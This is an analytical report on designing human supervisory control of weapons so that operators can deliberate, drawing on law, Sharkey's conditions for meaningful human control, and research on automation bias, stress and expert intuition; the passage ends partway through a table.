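# Designing supervisory control of weapons so that operators deliberate while the situation changes

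## Supervisory control of weapons and the two kinds of reasoning

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for a machine, monitors it and intervenes when necessary, while the machine carries out the task. Pilots supervise autopilots this way, and control-room staff supervise power stations. In many weapons, software finds, ranks or attacks targets, while an operator supervises the software and can approve, change or stop an attack. The operator may also be the commander or may report to one, depending on the force.

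Operators can contribute very different things to a decision to attack, since one may weigh the evidence and another may approve the attack because the system recommended it. Design has some influence on which of these happens, through who or what proposes the target, what the screen shows, when an alert sounds, how much time the operator has and how many other tasks the operator is doing. The usual argument for taking these details seriously comes from psychology, and holds that people reason in two ways and that supervising a machine under pressure favours the less careful one. Psychologists dispute this division, but the argument for design needs only part of it.

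### What a supervisor does

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did much to shape the concept of supervisory control. In 1983 he chaired a workshop of nine experts for the US National Research Council, and he and Hennessy edited the results in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (1984). The term rests on an analogy with managing people. A manager gives general directives, and the staff work out the details and report back with a summary.

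Sheridan and Hennessy define supervisory control in a strict sense and a broad one. In the strict sense, the computer closes a control loop by sensing, acting, sensing the effect and adjusting, with only blanket authorization from the person. A gun that tracks and shoots down incoming missiles by itself fits this definition. In the broad sense, the computer may only condense masses of data into a display, or turn a general command into detailed actions without immediate feedback. This includes decision-support systems, which gather information or recommend targets and actions but do not release the weapon themselves. The supervisor may find it hard to tell the two kinds of control apart, because they always see and act through the computer.

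The supervisor works in a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the experience. A list published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) includes a sixth step, diagnosing a problem, before intervening. In the simplest case, supervision consists of a single override. In Sheridan and Hennessy's example, an elevator operator sees a passenger approaching and reverses the closing door.

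They also point out that a supervisor cannot be aware of everything in a complex system at once, and might be unable to assess all the relevant factors even with access to them. This limit matters a good deal for weapons. An ideal system would therefore provide exactly the information appropriate to a particular decision, in the most understandable form. It would also alert the supervisor to conditions that need attention, and suggest courses of action or lay out their likely results. Most of this is uncontroversial, but suggesting a course of action is harder to defend when the action is an attack, because an operator who receives a suggestion may stop looking for alternatives.

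Operators act on how trustworthy a system seems to them, which can differ from how trustworthy it is. An operator who trusts too little wastes time checking low-level functions. Operators can also trust too much. Sheridan and Hennessy cite work by Wood from 1982 in which relatively novice operators sometimes handed a task to a computer algorithm although readily available evidence showed that they did it better and faster themselves.

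### One engagement from detection to impact

An engagement is the use of a weapon against a particular target. Suppose a drone is watching a rural road while software searches its video for vehicles carrying rockets.

Before anything appears on the road, someone chooses the area, the hours, the kinds of object the software looks for and the confidence level required to report one. Sheridan calls this planning and instructing, and it determines much of what follows. The software then detects an object, such as a truck beside a farm building. The operator usually has no part in detection and sees only the result. If the software misses a second truck, nothing on the screen prompts the operator to look for it.

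The next step is identification, in which the software labels the truck a rocket carrier. The operator can examine the video, ask for another angle, or check whether the farm owns a truck with long pipes on its bed. The step after that is approval, the decision to attack this truck with this weapon now. Some systems replace approval with a veto window, a limited time in which the operator can stop an engagement that otherwise goes ahead. After approval, someone releases the weapon. If there is a delay before release, the operator can use it for revalidation, which means checking that the reasons for approving the attack still hold.

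Operators can still control some weapons after release. If the missile in this case has a data link and flies for half a minute, the operator can divert it when a family car pulls up beside the truck. If it has no link, nobody can divert it. After impact, the operator can assess the damage, but the lessons can only help with later decisions.

The fastest defensive weapons compress all these steps. Phalanx, a gun that protects ships, performs search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment by itself, according to a US Navy description that the roboticist Ronald Arkin quoted in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), the International Committee of the Red Cross's report on a meeting it held in Geneva. Sharkey and Brehm (2014) point out in *Losing control of our humanity* that such systems finish within seconds, so operators can do little more than switch them on and off.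 People have to deliberate about their use earlier, when deciding where and against what to switch them on.

A related problem arises with any weapon that is triggered by its surroundings after activation. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, observe that the user of such a weapon does not know the specific target, or when and where force will be applied. An operator who approves its use therefore approves a category of attacks before knowing the facts of any particular one.

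### The three legal judgments

International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, requires the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks to make three judgments. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions contains the standard wording of these requirements.

Distinction concerns whether the target is military. Attackers may aim at combatants, at military objectives such as a rocket launcher, and at civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting. They must spare other civilians, and also fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. When it is unclear whether a person is a civilian, the Protocol requires attackers to presume that they are.

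Proportionality applies once the target has passed that test. An attack is unlawful if the expected incidental harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Harm and advantage share no unit of measurement. ICRAC, a group of researchers that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, therefore argues in its *Technical statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control* (2014) that the comparison requires the deliberative reasoning of an experienced commander and cannot be reduced to calculation.

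Precautions in attack are duties of care. Those planning an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target, and must choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Because of this last duty, a changing situation matters legally as well as tactically. In the invented case, the operator has already judged proportionality when the family car arrives, and must then judge it again.

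Better image recognition solves only part of this problem. Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems* (2018), a report of a Geneva event, records the analyst Paul Scharre's remark that technical experts in 2014 did not expect machines to become good at recognising objects, but that by 2018 machines could do it. Sharkey and Brehm had already distinguished recognising a target from judging whether attacking it is legitimate. Correctly recognising a truck does not establish that anyone may attack it, or that the attack as a whole is permissible.

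### Automatic and deliberative reasoning

The link from law to psychology is largely the work of Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield and for years the chair of ICRAC. His 2018 working paper, *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, divides human reasoning into two kinds. Automatic reasoning is fast and effortless, and it tends to lead people to accept the first coherent account. People rely on it when they ride a bicycle or play tennis. Deliberative reasoning is slow and takes effort, and people use it to weigh evidence and alternatives, as in a diplomatic decision. It depends on attention and working memory, the small store in which people hold and compare information for a few moments, so stress or a demand for a quick answer can disrupt it.

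On this account, automatic processes start first, and people can override them in novel circumstances or when a task needs active attention. Nobody could function without automatic reasoning, and skilled people can recognise some situations correctly at a glance. Sharkey does not treat it as a defect, but he objects to relying on it to decide whether a target is legitimate, and he names four liabilities.

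The first is that automatic reasoning neglects ambiguity and suppresses doubt. When something in an unclear scene might be a legitimate target, an operator reasoning automatically becomes certain that it is one and doesn't look for other interpretations. For the law of distinction this is about the worst possible error, because the presumption of civilian status helps only if the operator notices the doubt.

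People reasoning automatically also infer and invent causes and intentions, building a story from a few fragments. Sharkey's example is people loading muckrakes onto a truck. An observer who expects fighters may see them loading rifles. Later details, such as a hurried departure, then fit the story too.

Another liability is a bias to believe and confirm. If a computer suggests a target, an operator who reasons only automatically will very probably accept it, and will then favour information that agrees with it. Sharkey connects this with automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to do nothing when it reports nothing, without looking for contrary evidence. The second truck on the road shows how doing nothing can be an error.

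Finally, people who reason automatically focus on the evidence in front of them and ignore what is absent. In Sharkey's hypothetical example, an operator sees a man firing a rifle and may judge him hostile, when a quick look around would show that he is shooting a wolf that is hunting his goats. The video of the man is accurate but leaves out the wolf and the goats, so the operator might correct the mistake with a wider view but not with a sharper picture of the man.

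Sharkey words these four points more confidently than the evidence warrants. He takes them, almost phrase for phrase, from a longer list in Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), a book for general readers that draws mainly on laboratory studies of judgment. For automation bias, he also cites an experiment by Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators who had only to approve the computer's choice were significantly less accurate when the computer was wrong. Sharkey cites no experiment with weapons for the other three liabilities, and he offers the rakes and the wolf only as illustrations. Those three are best read as hypotheses about what could go wrong at a targeting screen. Each gives a designer something to test, such as whether operators who see the wider scene approve fewer mistaken targets.

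### Five conditions for meaningful human control

Sharkey ends the working paper with five necessary conditions for meaningful human control. In paraphrase, whoever directs the attack, whether commander or operator, should:

1. be fully aware of the situation in the target area, and of its context, when starting a specific attack;
2. be able to perceive and react to changes or unanticipated situations since the planning of the attack, such as a change in the legitimacy of a target;
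3. take an active part in the attack with their own thinking;
4. have enough time to deliberate on the nature of the target, the necessity and appropriateness of attacking it, and the likely incidental and possible accidental effects;
5. have a means of rapidly suspending or aborting the attack.

The first condition draws on situation awareness, a human-factors term for perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. An operator lacks situation awareness if they see the car approaching the truck but do not anticipate that it will arrive before the missile does.

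Engineers must provide the means of aborting an attack, which requires a control the operator can reach, a working link and a weapon that responds in time. Awareness of the scene and of changes in it also depends heavily on design, because a remote operator knows the target area largely through sensors, displays and alerts, though intelligence reports and training contribute as well. Engineers also affect how much time the operator has to think, since they determine how early a system detects something and how long a veto window lasts. Commanders affect it by deciding how many tasks one operator handles, and the enemy's actions affect it too. Unlike the other requirements, active thinking cannot be built into a system. A designer can require an operator to record a reason before approving, but the operator can still type the same few words every time.

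Two of the conditions look incomplete. If Sheridan and Hennessy are right about the limits of supervisors, operators cannot be aware of everything, so a more workable reading of "full" awareness is awareness of whatever could change this decision. Someone would still have to determine in advance what could. Sharkey's wording covers the target area but omits the machine, whereas iPRAW, the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, asks that the operator understand both the environment and the mode the system is in. An operator could see the target area perfectly and still fail to stop a wrongful attack because they believe the system is waiting for approval, when it will attack unless they veto it in time.

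Controls on the weapon and its environment can take some of the burden off the operator. Boulanin and colleagues distinguish controls on the weapon's parameters of use, controls on the environment, and controls through human–machine interaction. Sharkey's list belongs mostly to the third category. Limiting a weapon to a small area for a short time, or keeping civilians out of that area, reduces the number of changes an operator has to notice. This can make the other conditions easier to meet, and may sometimes help more than any improvement to the screen.

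The conditions predate the psychological case now made for them. Sharkey and Brehm published nearly the same wording in February 2014 under the name "engaged human control". They referred to automation bias but not to the two kinds of reasoning. In late March Sharkey spoke at the ICRC's expert meeting in Geneva, which brought together 21 states and 13 independent experts. He listed deliberative reasoning among the strengths of people, and rapid response and searching large data sets among those of computers. At the same meeting, Arkin stressed how badly people behave in war, citing revenge, poor training and unclear orders among the causes of atrocities. He argued that autonomous systems might eventually cause fewer civilian casualties than soldiers do.

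Sharkey's summary suggests a partial answer. When people fail at a task, it may be because the task requires them to work in a way that does not suit human psychology, so their failure does not show that a machine would do better. This is the core of the argument for design. It is a reasonable reply to concerns about operator error, but it has less force against Arkin's example of revenge, since people can plan revenge with great deliberation.

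A separate UN meeting of experts took place in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014, and its programme, in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of Experts*, includes a debate between the two men. There, ICRAC presented the conditions as a list of three: awareness of the scene and of changes, active thought with enough time for it, and a means of aborting the attack. Thomas Nash of the campaign group Article 36 went further, suggesting that the principles of humanity behind the existing law can be seen to require "deliberative moral reasoning, by human beings, over individual attacks" (Reaching Critical Will, 2014). He was proposing a way to read the law, and the treaty texts do not contain the phrase.

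Sharkey's *Staying in the loop* (2016), a chapter in a volume on autonomous weapons, based the type of control that weapons require on the psychology of decisions. The 2018 paper split the three conditions into five and put the primer on reasoning ahead of them, shortly before the treaty talks moved on to other formulas. Sharkey wavered on whether a program may select a target that a person merely approves. He and Brehm rejected such arrangements, but at the March 2014 meeting he thought approval could be acceptable given adequate time, and in 2018 he rejected it again. The question matters because designers might be able to provide enough time, if that would make approval thoughtful. If it would not, the remedy is to let people choose the targets.

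### Whether reasoning comes in two kinds

Sharkey calls the division between automatic and deliberative reasoning well established and backed by more than a century of research. Many psychologists accept some version of it, but its exact form is in dispute.

Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich defended the division in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013), but with fewer defining features than the popular version has. They define Type 1 processes as those that run autonomously once triggered and do not need working memory, and Type 2 processes as those that do need it and allow people to think about hypothetical situations. Speed, lack of awareness and proneness to error often go with Type 1 but are not part of its definition. Evans and Stanovich also reject the idea that fast thinking produces the errors and slow thinking the right answers. People can reason at length and still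 keep their initial wrong answer, with a better justification for it.

David Melnikoff and John Bargh criticized the typology itself in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018). They argue that dividing mental processes into two types requires the features of each type to occur together, so that an unintentional process is also unconscious, effortless and hard to control. They find little evidence for this. An experienced driver, for example, brakes for a pedestrian intentionally and consciously, but with almost no effort. If the features vary separately, calling a judgment automatic because it was fast doesn't reliably show whether the person could have controlled it.

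In *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking* (2021), Wim De Neys argues that the available evidence cannot settle whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree, and that little depends on the answer. His later work concerns when people begin to deliberate. In experiments by De Neys and colleagues, participants answered reasoning puzzles quickly while holding a pattern in memory, then answered again without the time pressure or the memory task. Many who were correct the second time had also been correct the first time. De Neys infers that people often have several intuitions at once, and that they start to deliberate when competing intuitions are about equally strong. The puzzles were problems of logic and probability with known answers, so the results are weak evidence about targeting decisions.

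A weaker version of the argument for design withstands these objections. It rests on two claims, neither of which requires the mind to have two separate systems. The first is that checking a first impression takes time and attention, which other demands can use up. This is consistent with all three positions. The second is that the way a task is arranged affects how often and how well people check, which has to be tested experimentally for each design measure.

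An operator can pause for a long time before approving a target without deliberating, so adding a delay does not guarantee deliberation. A quick refusal may also be sound. If De Neys is right about what triggers deliberation, a screen that presents a single clear interpretation may remove the conflict that would have made the operator stop, even when there is plenty of time. The important measure is therefore whether operators reject the targets they should reject while still approving the sound ones.

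## What time pressure, stress and distraction do to reasoning

Checking a first impression takes time and attention, and an operator supervising a weapon may be short of both. Time pressure limits how much evidence the operator can gather before deciding. Stress changes how people think even when nobody is hurrying them, and distraction takes their attention away from the task. These conditions often occur together, since people who expect a deadline can feel stressed well before it arrives, but they call for different remedies. Extra time helps a hurried operator, but it may do little for one who is frightened or whose attention has drifted after three hours of watching an empty road.

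### Time pressure

Psychologists often describe a quick decision as a process in which a person accumulates evidence and commits to an answer when the balance in its favour reaches a threshold. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) notes that this threshold may drop when time is limited. The person then decides sooner, on less evidence, and is more likely to be wrong.

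Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off between speed and accuracy. Suppose each look at a vehicle independently points to the right answer 60 percent of the time. An operator who waits until one answer is four looks ahead of the other will be right about 84 percent of the time, after 13 looks on average. An operator who stops at a lead of two needs about 4 looks on average but is right 69 percent of the time. Suppose also that a decision-support system recommends the wrong answer, and the operator counts the recommendation as one look for that answer. The patient operator's accuracy falls from 84 to 73 percent, and the hurried operator's from 69 to 42 percent. If people decide this way, a wrong recommendation does more harm when they are in a hurry.

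A second look from the same angle adds little to the first, and the situation may change while the operator waits. Neerincx and colleagues point out that people in changing conditions must keep judging whether more information will improve the decision or only delay it. Sometimes the operator is right to decide on less evidence.

The best recent evidence on how time limits affect people advised by a machine comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), which reports three experiments from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. Participants were given seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that comes to mind first is wrong. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants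 with access to a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o could consult it as much as they liked. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

The first experiment tested 359 people in a university laboratory. The 121 participants without a chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. The other 238 had a chatbot and consulted it on slightly more than half of their puzzles. They solved 71.0 percent of the puzzles for which it had the right answer and only 31.5 percent of those for which it had the wrong one. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8 percent of the time. Having the chatbot also raised their average confidence from 65 to 77 out of 100, although about half of its answers were wrong.

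Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from automation bias, which concerns particular errors, by arguing that the person stops reasoning altogether. Their data do not quite establish that people stop reasoning. The chatbot's wrong answer was also the intuitive one, and people without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so some participants who appeared to follow it would have made the same mistake alone. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure of the harm. That figure probably understates the effect on people who consulted the chatbot, because it includes the many answers that participants gave without doing so.

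The second experiment had 485 participants, some in the laboratory and some online. Shaw and Nave gave 228 of them 30 seconds for each puzzle and the rest unlimited time. Everyone had access to the chatbot except on one randomly placed puzzle, which served as the baseline. In the table below, "regular users" are participants who consulted the chatbot at least twice.

| Shaw and Nave's second experiment | No time limit | 30 seconds |
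|---|---|---|
| Correct without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Regular users correct when the chatbot was right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Regular users correct when the chatbot was wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |
| Followed the chatbot when they consulted it and it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed the chatbot when they consulted it and it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The time limit made people less accurate with and without the chatbot, partly because late answers counted as wrong. It did not make them follow wrong advice more often. Shaw and Nave also found no reliable increase in the harm from wrong advice under the limit, although the accumulation model would suggest one. The puzzles may be a poor test of that model, because people solve them by working something out rather than by looking again.

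*There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, a newspaper column by Gupta (2026), gives a different impression, reporting that the odds of people giving in to a wrong chatbot rather than overruling it were about three times as high under the 30-second limit. The figure appears in Shaw and Nave's paper as an odds ratio of 3.19, from an analysis that pools all three experiments. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.03 to 9.88, so the true effect could be close to nothing. The ratio also compares people who followed the wrong advice with people who rejected it and then solved the puzzle. Under the time limit, the share of people who did the latter fell from about 18 percent to 6 percent, while the share who rejected the advice but still got the puzzle wrong rose from about 6 percent to 14 percent. Hurried participants therefore resisted the chatbot about as often as others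 did, but were less able to find the right answer themselves.

An operator who rejects a proposed target does not have to find a better one, because they can hold fire instead. A hurried operator might therefore do better than these participants at stopping wrongful attacks. But they might also reject correct warnings, which can be fatal on a ship under missile attack. The experiment gives some reason for concern, because participants under the time limit followed correct advice less often, although running out of time may explain part of the drop.

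In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some of the 450 online participants for each correct answer and immediately told them whether they were right. These participants overrode wrong advice 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.0 percent in the control group. Payment and immediate feedback together therefore made people more likely to reject wrong advice, but they still followed it more than half the time. The experiments show how readily people adopt a machine's answer, but they used short puzzles with known answers and no danger to anyone, so they cannot give an error rate for targeting.

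### Stress

Stress can impair reasoning even without a deadline. In *The Effects of Acute Stress on Core Executive Functions* (2016), Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas combined the results of many laboratory experiments and found that stress impairs working memory and the ability to switch between ways of thinking. An operator needs working memory to keep a second interpretation of a scene in mind while examining the first. Neerincx and colleagues add that stressed people attend to fewer things, consider fewer alternatives and become more committed to their initial choice.

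In 1987, the psychologist Giora Keinan tested how stress affects the search for alternatives. He asked 101 undergraduates to solve decision problems on a computer. Some worked under a threat of electric shocks that they could control, some under a threat that they could not control, and the rest under no threat. Both threatened groups were significantly more likely to answer before considering all the available alternatives, and they searched less systematically. Whether they could control the threat made no difference. How participants searched was also correlated with whether they answered correctly. The problems had no time limit, so time pressure cannot explain the effect of the threat.

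Stress also seems to make people accept weaker explanations. In *The impact of semantic distance and induced stress on analogical reasoning*, participants did mental arithmetic that made them mildly anxious, then judged whether analogies were valid. They were less accurate than a control group, mainly because they accepted more invalid analogies. They tended to accept an analogy when the words within each pair were related, even if the two relationships did not match. An example would be "bird is to nest as dog is to bark." Sharkey's worry about people mistaking rakes for rifles is similar, since the observer in his example accepts details that fit together loosely without checking the connection. The experiment gives that worry some support, though it used word problems rather than images.

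In an experiment described by New York University, participants learned to associate some images with electric shocks and others with safety. A day later, after putting one group under stress, the researchers began pairing a formerly safe image with shocks. The stressed group showed a weaker physical response to the new threat, which suggests that they had not fully updated what they had learned. For an operator who has already approved a target, the crucial change is usually that something that looked hostile turns out to be harmless. The experiment does not show that stress also slows this opposite kind of updating, but it is a reason to test for it.

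Studies of police officers test decisions about force more directly. Nieuwenhuys and colleagues (2012), in *Shoot or don't shoot?*, showed 36 officers videos of suspects who appeared suddenly and either fired a gun or surrendered without one. A cannon that could fire small plastic bullets at the officers was on in one condition and off in the other. With the cannon on, officers were more inclined to shoot and more often shot suspects who were surrendering. Their gaze did not appear to change, so the researchers concluded that anxious officers relied more on what they expected to see.

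*Effects of threat on police officers shooting behavior* reports a similar gap between seeing and acting. A suspect approached officers with either a plastic knife or a more threatening electrical one. Officers shot earlier at the suspect with the electrical knife, but when they only said when they would shoot, the type of knife made no difference. They judged distance the same with either knife, so if these results apply to weapons operators, a sharper image will not correct the effect of fear. The results also suggest that a test in which operators describe what they would do may miss errors they would make with a live weapon.

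In *Severe Decrements in Cognition Function and Mood Induced by Sleep Loss, Heat, Dehydration, and Undernutrition During Simulated Combat* (2005), Lieberman and colleagues followed 31 men from an elite US Army unit through a 53-hour exercise in hot weather, during which the men slept for about three hours in total. They did worse on tests of vigilance, reaction time, attention, memory and reasoning. The study cannot separate the effects of fear, heat, hunger and exhaustion, and a drone crew in an air-conditioned cabin may experience few of them. It is more relevant to soldiers who control a weapon from the front, and to anyone who has gone two nights without sleep.

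Laycock, in a doctoral thesis on threat and decisions, calls the findings on stress mixed and partly blames experiments in which the threat was unrelated to the decision. In a virtual world where the two were connected, Laycock's participants performed worse under threat and improved more slowly. They were also less likely to stick with a given choice, which does not fit the simple account that stress makes people rigid. The effect of stress may also depend on how people assess their own ability. *Decisions Under Distress* distinguishes a challenge, which people believe they can cope with, from a threat, whose demands seem greater than their resources. A trained crew and a new one could therefore respond differently to the same radar screen.

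### Too much to do and too little

An operator can lose track of a target when many other things need attention. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) describes the work of officers who defend a US Navy ship against aircraft. To judge whether one aircraft is a threat, they would ideally consider about twelve variables, such as its speed, altitude, course and radar emissions. Several aircraft may need attention at once, and their data keep changing. The officers must also remember which aircraft they have warned and how each responded, while keeping colleagues informed. Hutchins and colleagues conclude that the load on memory easily exceeds human capacity. Five aircraft would already give an officer about 60 values to follow.

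This kind of overload can create time pressure, but it is a different problem. An officer with one minute to consider one aircraft may be able to reason carefully about it. With ten minutes for ten aircraft, the officer has the same average time for each, but has to interrupt one line of thought to take up another and later remember where the first stopped.

Boredom can have the same result. Mary Cummings, whose experiment on supervising Tomahawk missiles Sharkey cites, studied boredom with colleagues in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013). Volunteers supervised several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. Software planned the vehicles' work, sometimes imperfectly, and needed the operator's input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted almost half the time and became less able to keep their attention on the task as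 the session went on.

Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time, so the results do not support a rule that operators must never look away. The best performer was attentive most of the time, but the runner-up scored only 1 percent lower despite being distracted for almost a third of the session. He checked the screen at intervals and gave it just enough attention to help the software when necessary. This strategy works if problems can wait until the operator next looks. It would be dangerous with a 20-second veto window, which could open and close between two glances.

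Long periods of watching can also impair an operator's attention. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They began to miss more of them within the first half hour. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, reviewing such research in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), conclude that watching for rare events uses up mental resources. Another explanation is that monotonous tasks make people mindless, so they stop trying. Experimenters tested this by comparing an ordinary watching task, in which people press a button when they see a rare signal, with a version designed to become routine, in which they press it for the common signals instead. Participants found both versions demanding and stressful, which is hard to reconcile with their having stopped trying. An operator may therefore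 be tired when a target finally appears, even if nothing has happened for hours.

People who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, face both monotony and overload. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this work weakens the abilities it requires. Users must follow large amounts of rapidly generated text while the agent repeatedly asks for permission to continue, and after many requests they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue. Their position paper relies partly on software developers' accounts of their own work, but a targeting system that made frequent requests for approval, nearly all of them sound, would create similar conditions. Limiting the number of tasks would relieve overload, but too few tasks could add to boredom.

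### Experts who recognise what they see

Research on experienced people at work casts doubt on this report's assumption so far that operators should deliberate more. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) collects work on naturalistic decision making, the study of how people make decisions in their usual jobs. In one chapter, Beach and Lipshitz argue that classical decision theory is an inappropriate standard for most human decisions. Meeting that standard means listing the options, rating each on every relevant dimension, weighting the ratings and choosing the option with the highest total, which a fire commander outside a burning building seldom has time to do.

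Gary Klein's alternative is the recognition-primed decision. An experienced person recognises a situation as a familiar type, which brings to mind a response that has worked before. They use whatever time they have to check whether the response is feasible, often by imagining how it would unfold. If it seems workable, they act without comparing it with other options. Hutchins and colleagues accept this account of experts and think formal comparison suits inexperienced people facing unfamiliar problems.

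In *Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments* (1996), Kaempf, Klein, Thordsen and Wolf analysed 14 incidents involving officers responsible for air defence on US Navy ships. The officers worked out what was happening by matching features of the situation with familiar patterns in 87 percent of cases, and by constructing a story to explain the evidence in 12 percent. When deciding what to do, they compared options in only about one case in twenty.

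These figures describe how officers decided, not how often they were right. The officers also reconstructed their reasoning afterwards, and may have forgotten doubts that came to nothing. Experienced commanders can act on false assessments, as two naval disasters show. In 1987 the commander of the USS Stark judged that an approaching aircraft was not a threat, and it attacked his ship, killing members of the crew. In 1988 the commander of the USS Vincennes mistook an airliner for an attacking aircraft and shot it down, killing everyone on board. These events led the Navy to begin the research programme to which Hutchins and colleagues belonged. The programme's later work included a decision aid based on how experts recognise situations.

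The objection still has force, because a rule that made every operator list and score alternatives could slow down skilled people without improving their decisions, and in an attack on a ship the delay could get the crew killed. Klein's account also includes deliberative reasoning, in the check that follows recognition. Designers could protect that check, for instance by leaving enough time for it, without requiring operators to treat every target as unfamiliar.

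### Whether target identification builds reliable intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein documented its successes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition is reliable only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for certain cues to indicate reliably what is going on, and people must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with good feedback. If either condition fails, a confident intuition may still be correct by luck, but the person's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. Chess and firefighting largely meet both conditions, but long-range political forecasting does not.

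Some military tasks come close to meeting these conditions. An anti-ship missile has to fly towards the ship, and it usually flies fast and low. Crews can practise against simulated missiles many times and learn after every attempt whether they were right. A practised officer who recognises this pattern deserves some trust, provided the simulations resemble a real attack.

Identifying an aircraft near a coast is harder than judging a burning building. According to Hutchins and colleagues, officers generally do not regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat and consider one below 10,000 feet more likely to be a threat, but many aircraft fly between those heights. An aircraft that slows down at low altitude may be aiming a weapon, or may have another reason to slow down. A pilot who does not respond to a radio warning may be hostile or may lack the equipment to hear it. Enemies also jam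 radar and imitate civilian behaviour, and once they know which cues operators rely on, they have a reason to change them.

Lack of feedback is probably the greater problem in attacks on people and vehicles among civilians. An operator who rejects a target seldom finds out whether it was legitimate. One who approves it can see that the missile hit the truck, but may never learn who was inside. If officials later count the dead as fighters without investigating, a mistaken decision will look correct. An operator can approve hundreds of attacks under these conditions and become faster and more confident without becoming more accurate. The participants in Shaw and Nave's third experiment learned within moments whether they were right, so their improvement may be hard to reproduce in these operators.

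Kahneman and Klein observe that professionals can be skilled at some parts of their work and unskilled at others. An operator may recognise a type of vehicle at a glance, because images with known answers are easy to collect for training. The same operator may have no comparable basis for judging whether the driver is a fighter. Later events may never settle whether a proportionality judgment was correct, because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. A system could reasonably let operators rely on recognition to identify vehicles and require them to check the other two judgments more carefully. This is difficult because operators can feel equally certain about all three.

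### Arkin's case for machines under stress

The evidence on stress can also support giving people less control over weapons, a possibility Ronald Arkin has argued for since 2004. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2020) summarises his view that people break the laws of war out of self-preservation, fear, anger and frustration. In his account, a robot has none of these feelings, and it can wait longer before firing at a suspected enemy because nobody dies if it waits too long and loses. Arkin therefore envisages weapons with built-in ethical restraints that might comply with the law better than soldiers do.

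Arkin has some evidence for the part of this claim about humans. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which about one in ten soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians, and those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report it. *Effects of threat, trait anxiety and state anxiety on police officers’ actions* (Renden, Landman and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments in which more anxious officers communicated worse during arrests and applied force less proportionately. Arkin also points to the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew may have interpreted incoming information to fit the attack they expected. He thinks a machine could avoid this error.

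Sharkey's main reply is that foreseeable developments in robotics and AI don't support the other half of the claim, that machines would apply the law better than people. A machine without fear can still mistake a rake for a rifle. It also needs to understand an unstructured scene and judge whether the expected harm is excessive. Sharkey wrote before the recent advances in AI, so his doubts about recognition carry less weight now. His doubts about legal judgment are harder to dismiss, because there is no agreed test of whether a machine weighs harm against military advantage correctly.

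Arkin's comparison is also weaker for operators who are far from the fighting. Much of his evidence, like the comparable research on police, concerns people who could be killed. An operator who controls a drone from another country can hold fire without risking their own life, which is the advantage Arkin claims for robots. Remote operators may still feel anger, or fear for the troops they are protecting, but an armed force can reduce the fear behind many bad decisions by moving operators away from the fighting, without giving up human judgment.

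Sharkey also warned that autonomous weapons could increase the pace of war beyond human control. If so, using them would add to the time pressure under which people reason badly. A comparison of people and machines under that pressure might well favour the machines, but partly because such weapons had sped up the fighting.

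## Who proposes the target, and what happens if the operator does nothing

Early in the design, designers decide whether the operator or the software proposes the target, and what happens to that target if the operator does nothing (the default). These choices partly determine how much harm a hurried or distracted operator can do. An operator who looks away delays the attack if the system is waiting for approval, but lets it happen during a veto window, when the system will attack unless the operator objects.

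### Five levels of control

Sharkey sorts weapons into five levels of control, which he adapted from research on supervising other machines. The table paraphrases his levels and adds what each requires of the operator and what happens if the operator does nothing.

| Sharkey's level | What the operator must do mentally | If the operator does nothing | Error that silence can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
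| 1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Find and identify the target, then judge whether to attack it | No attack | A dangerous target escapes |
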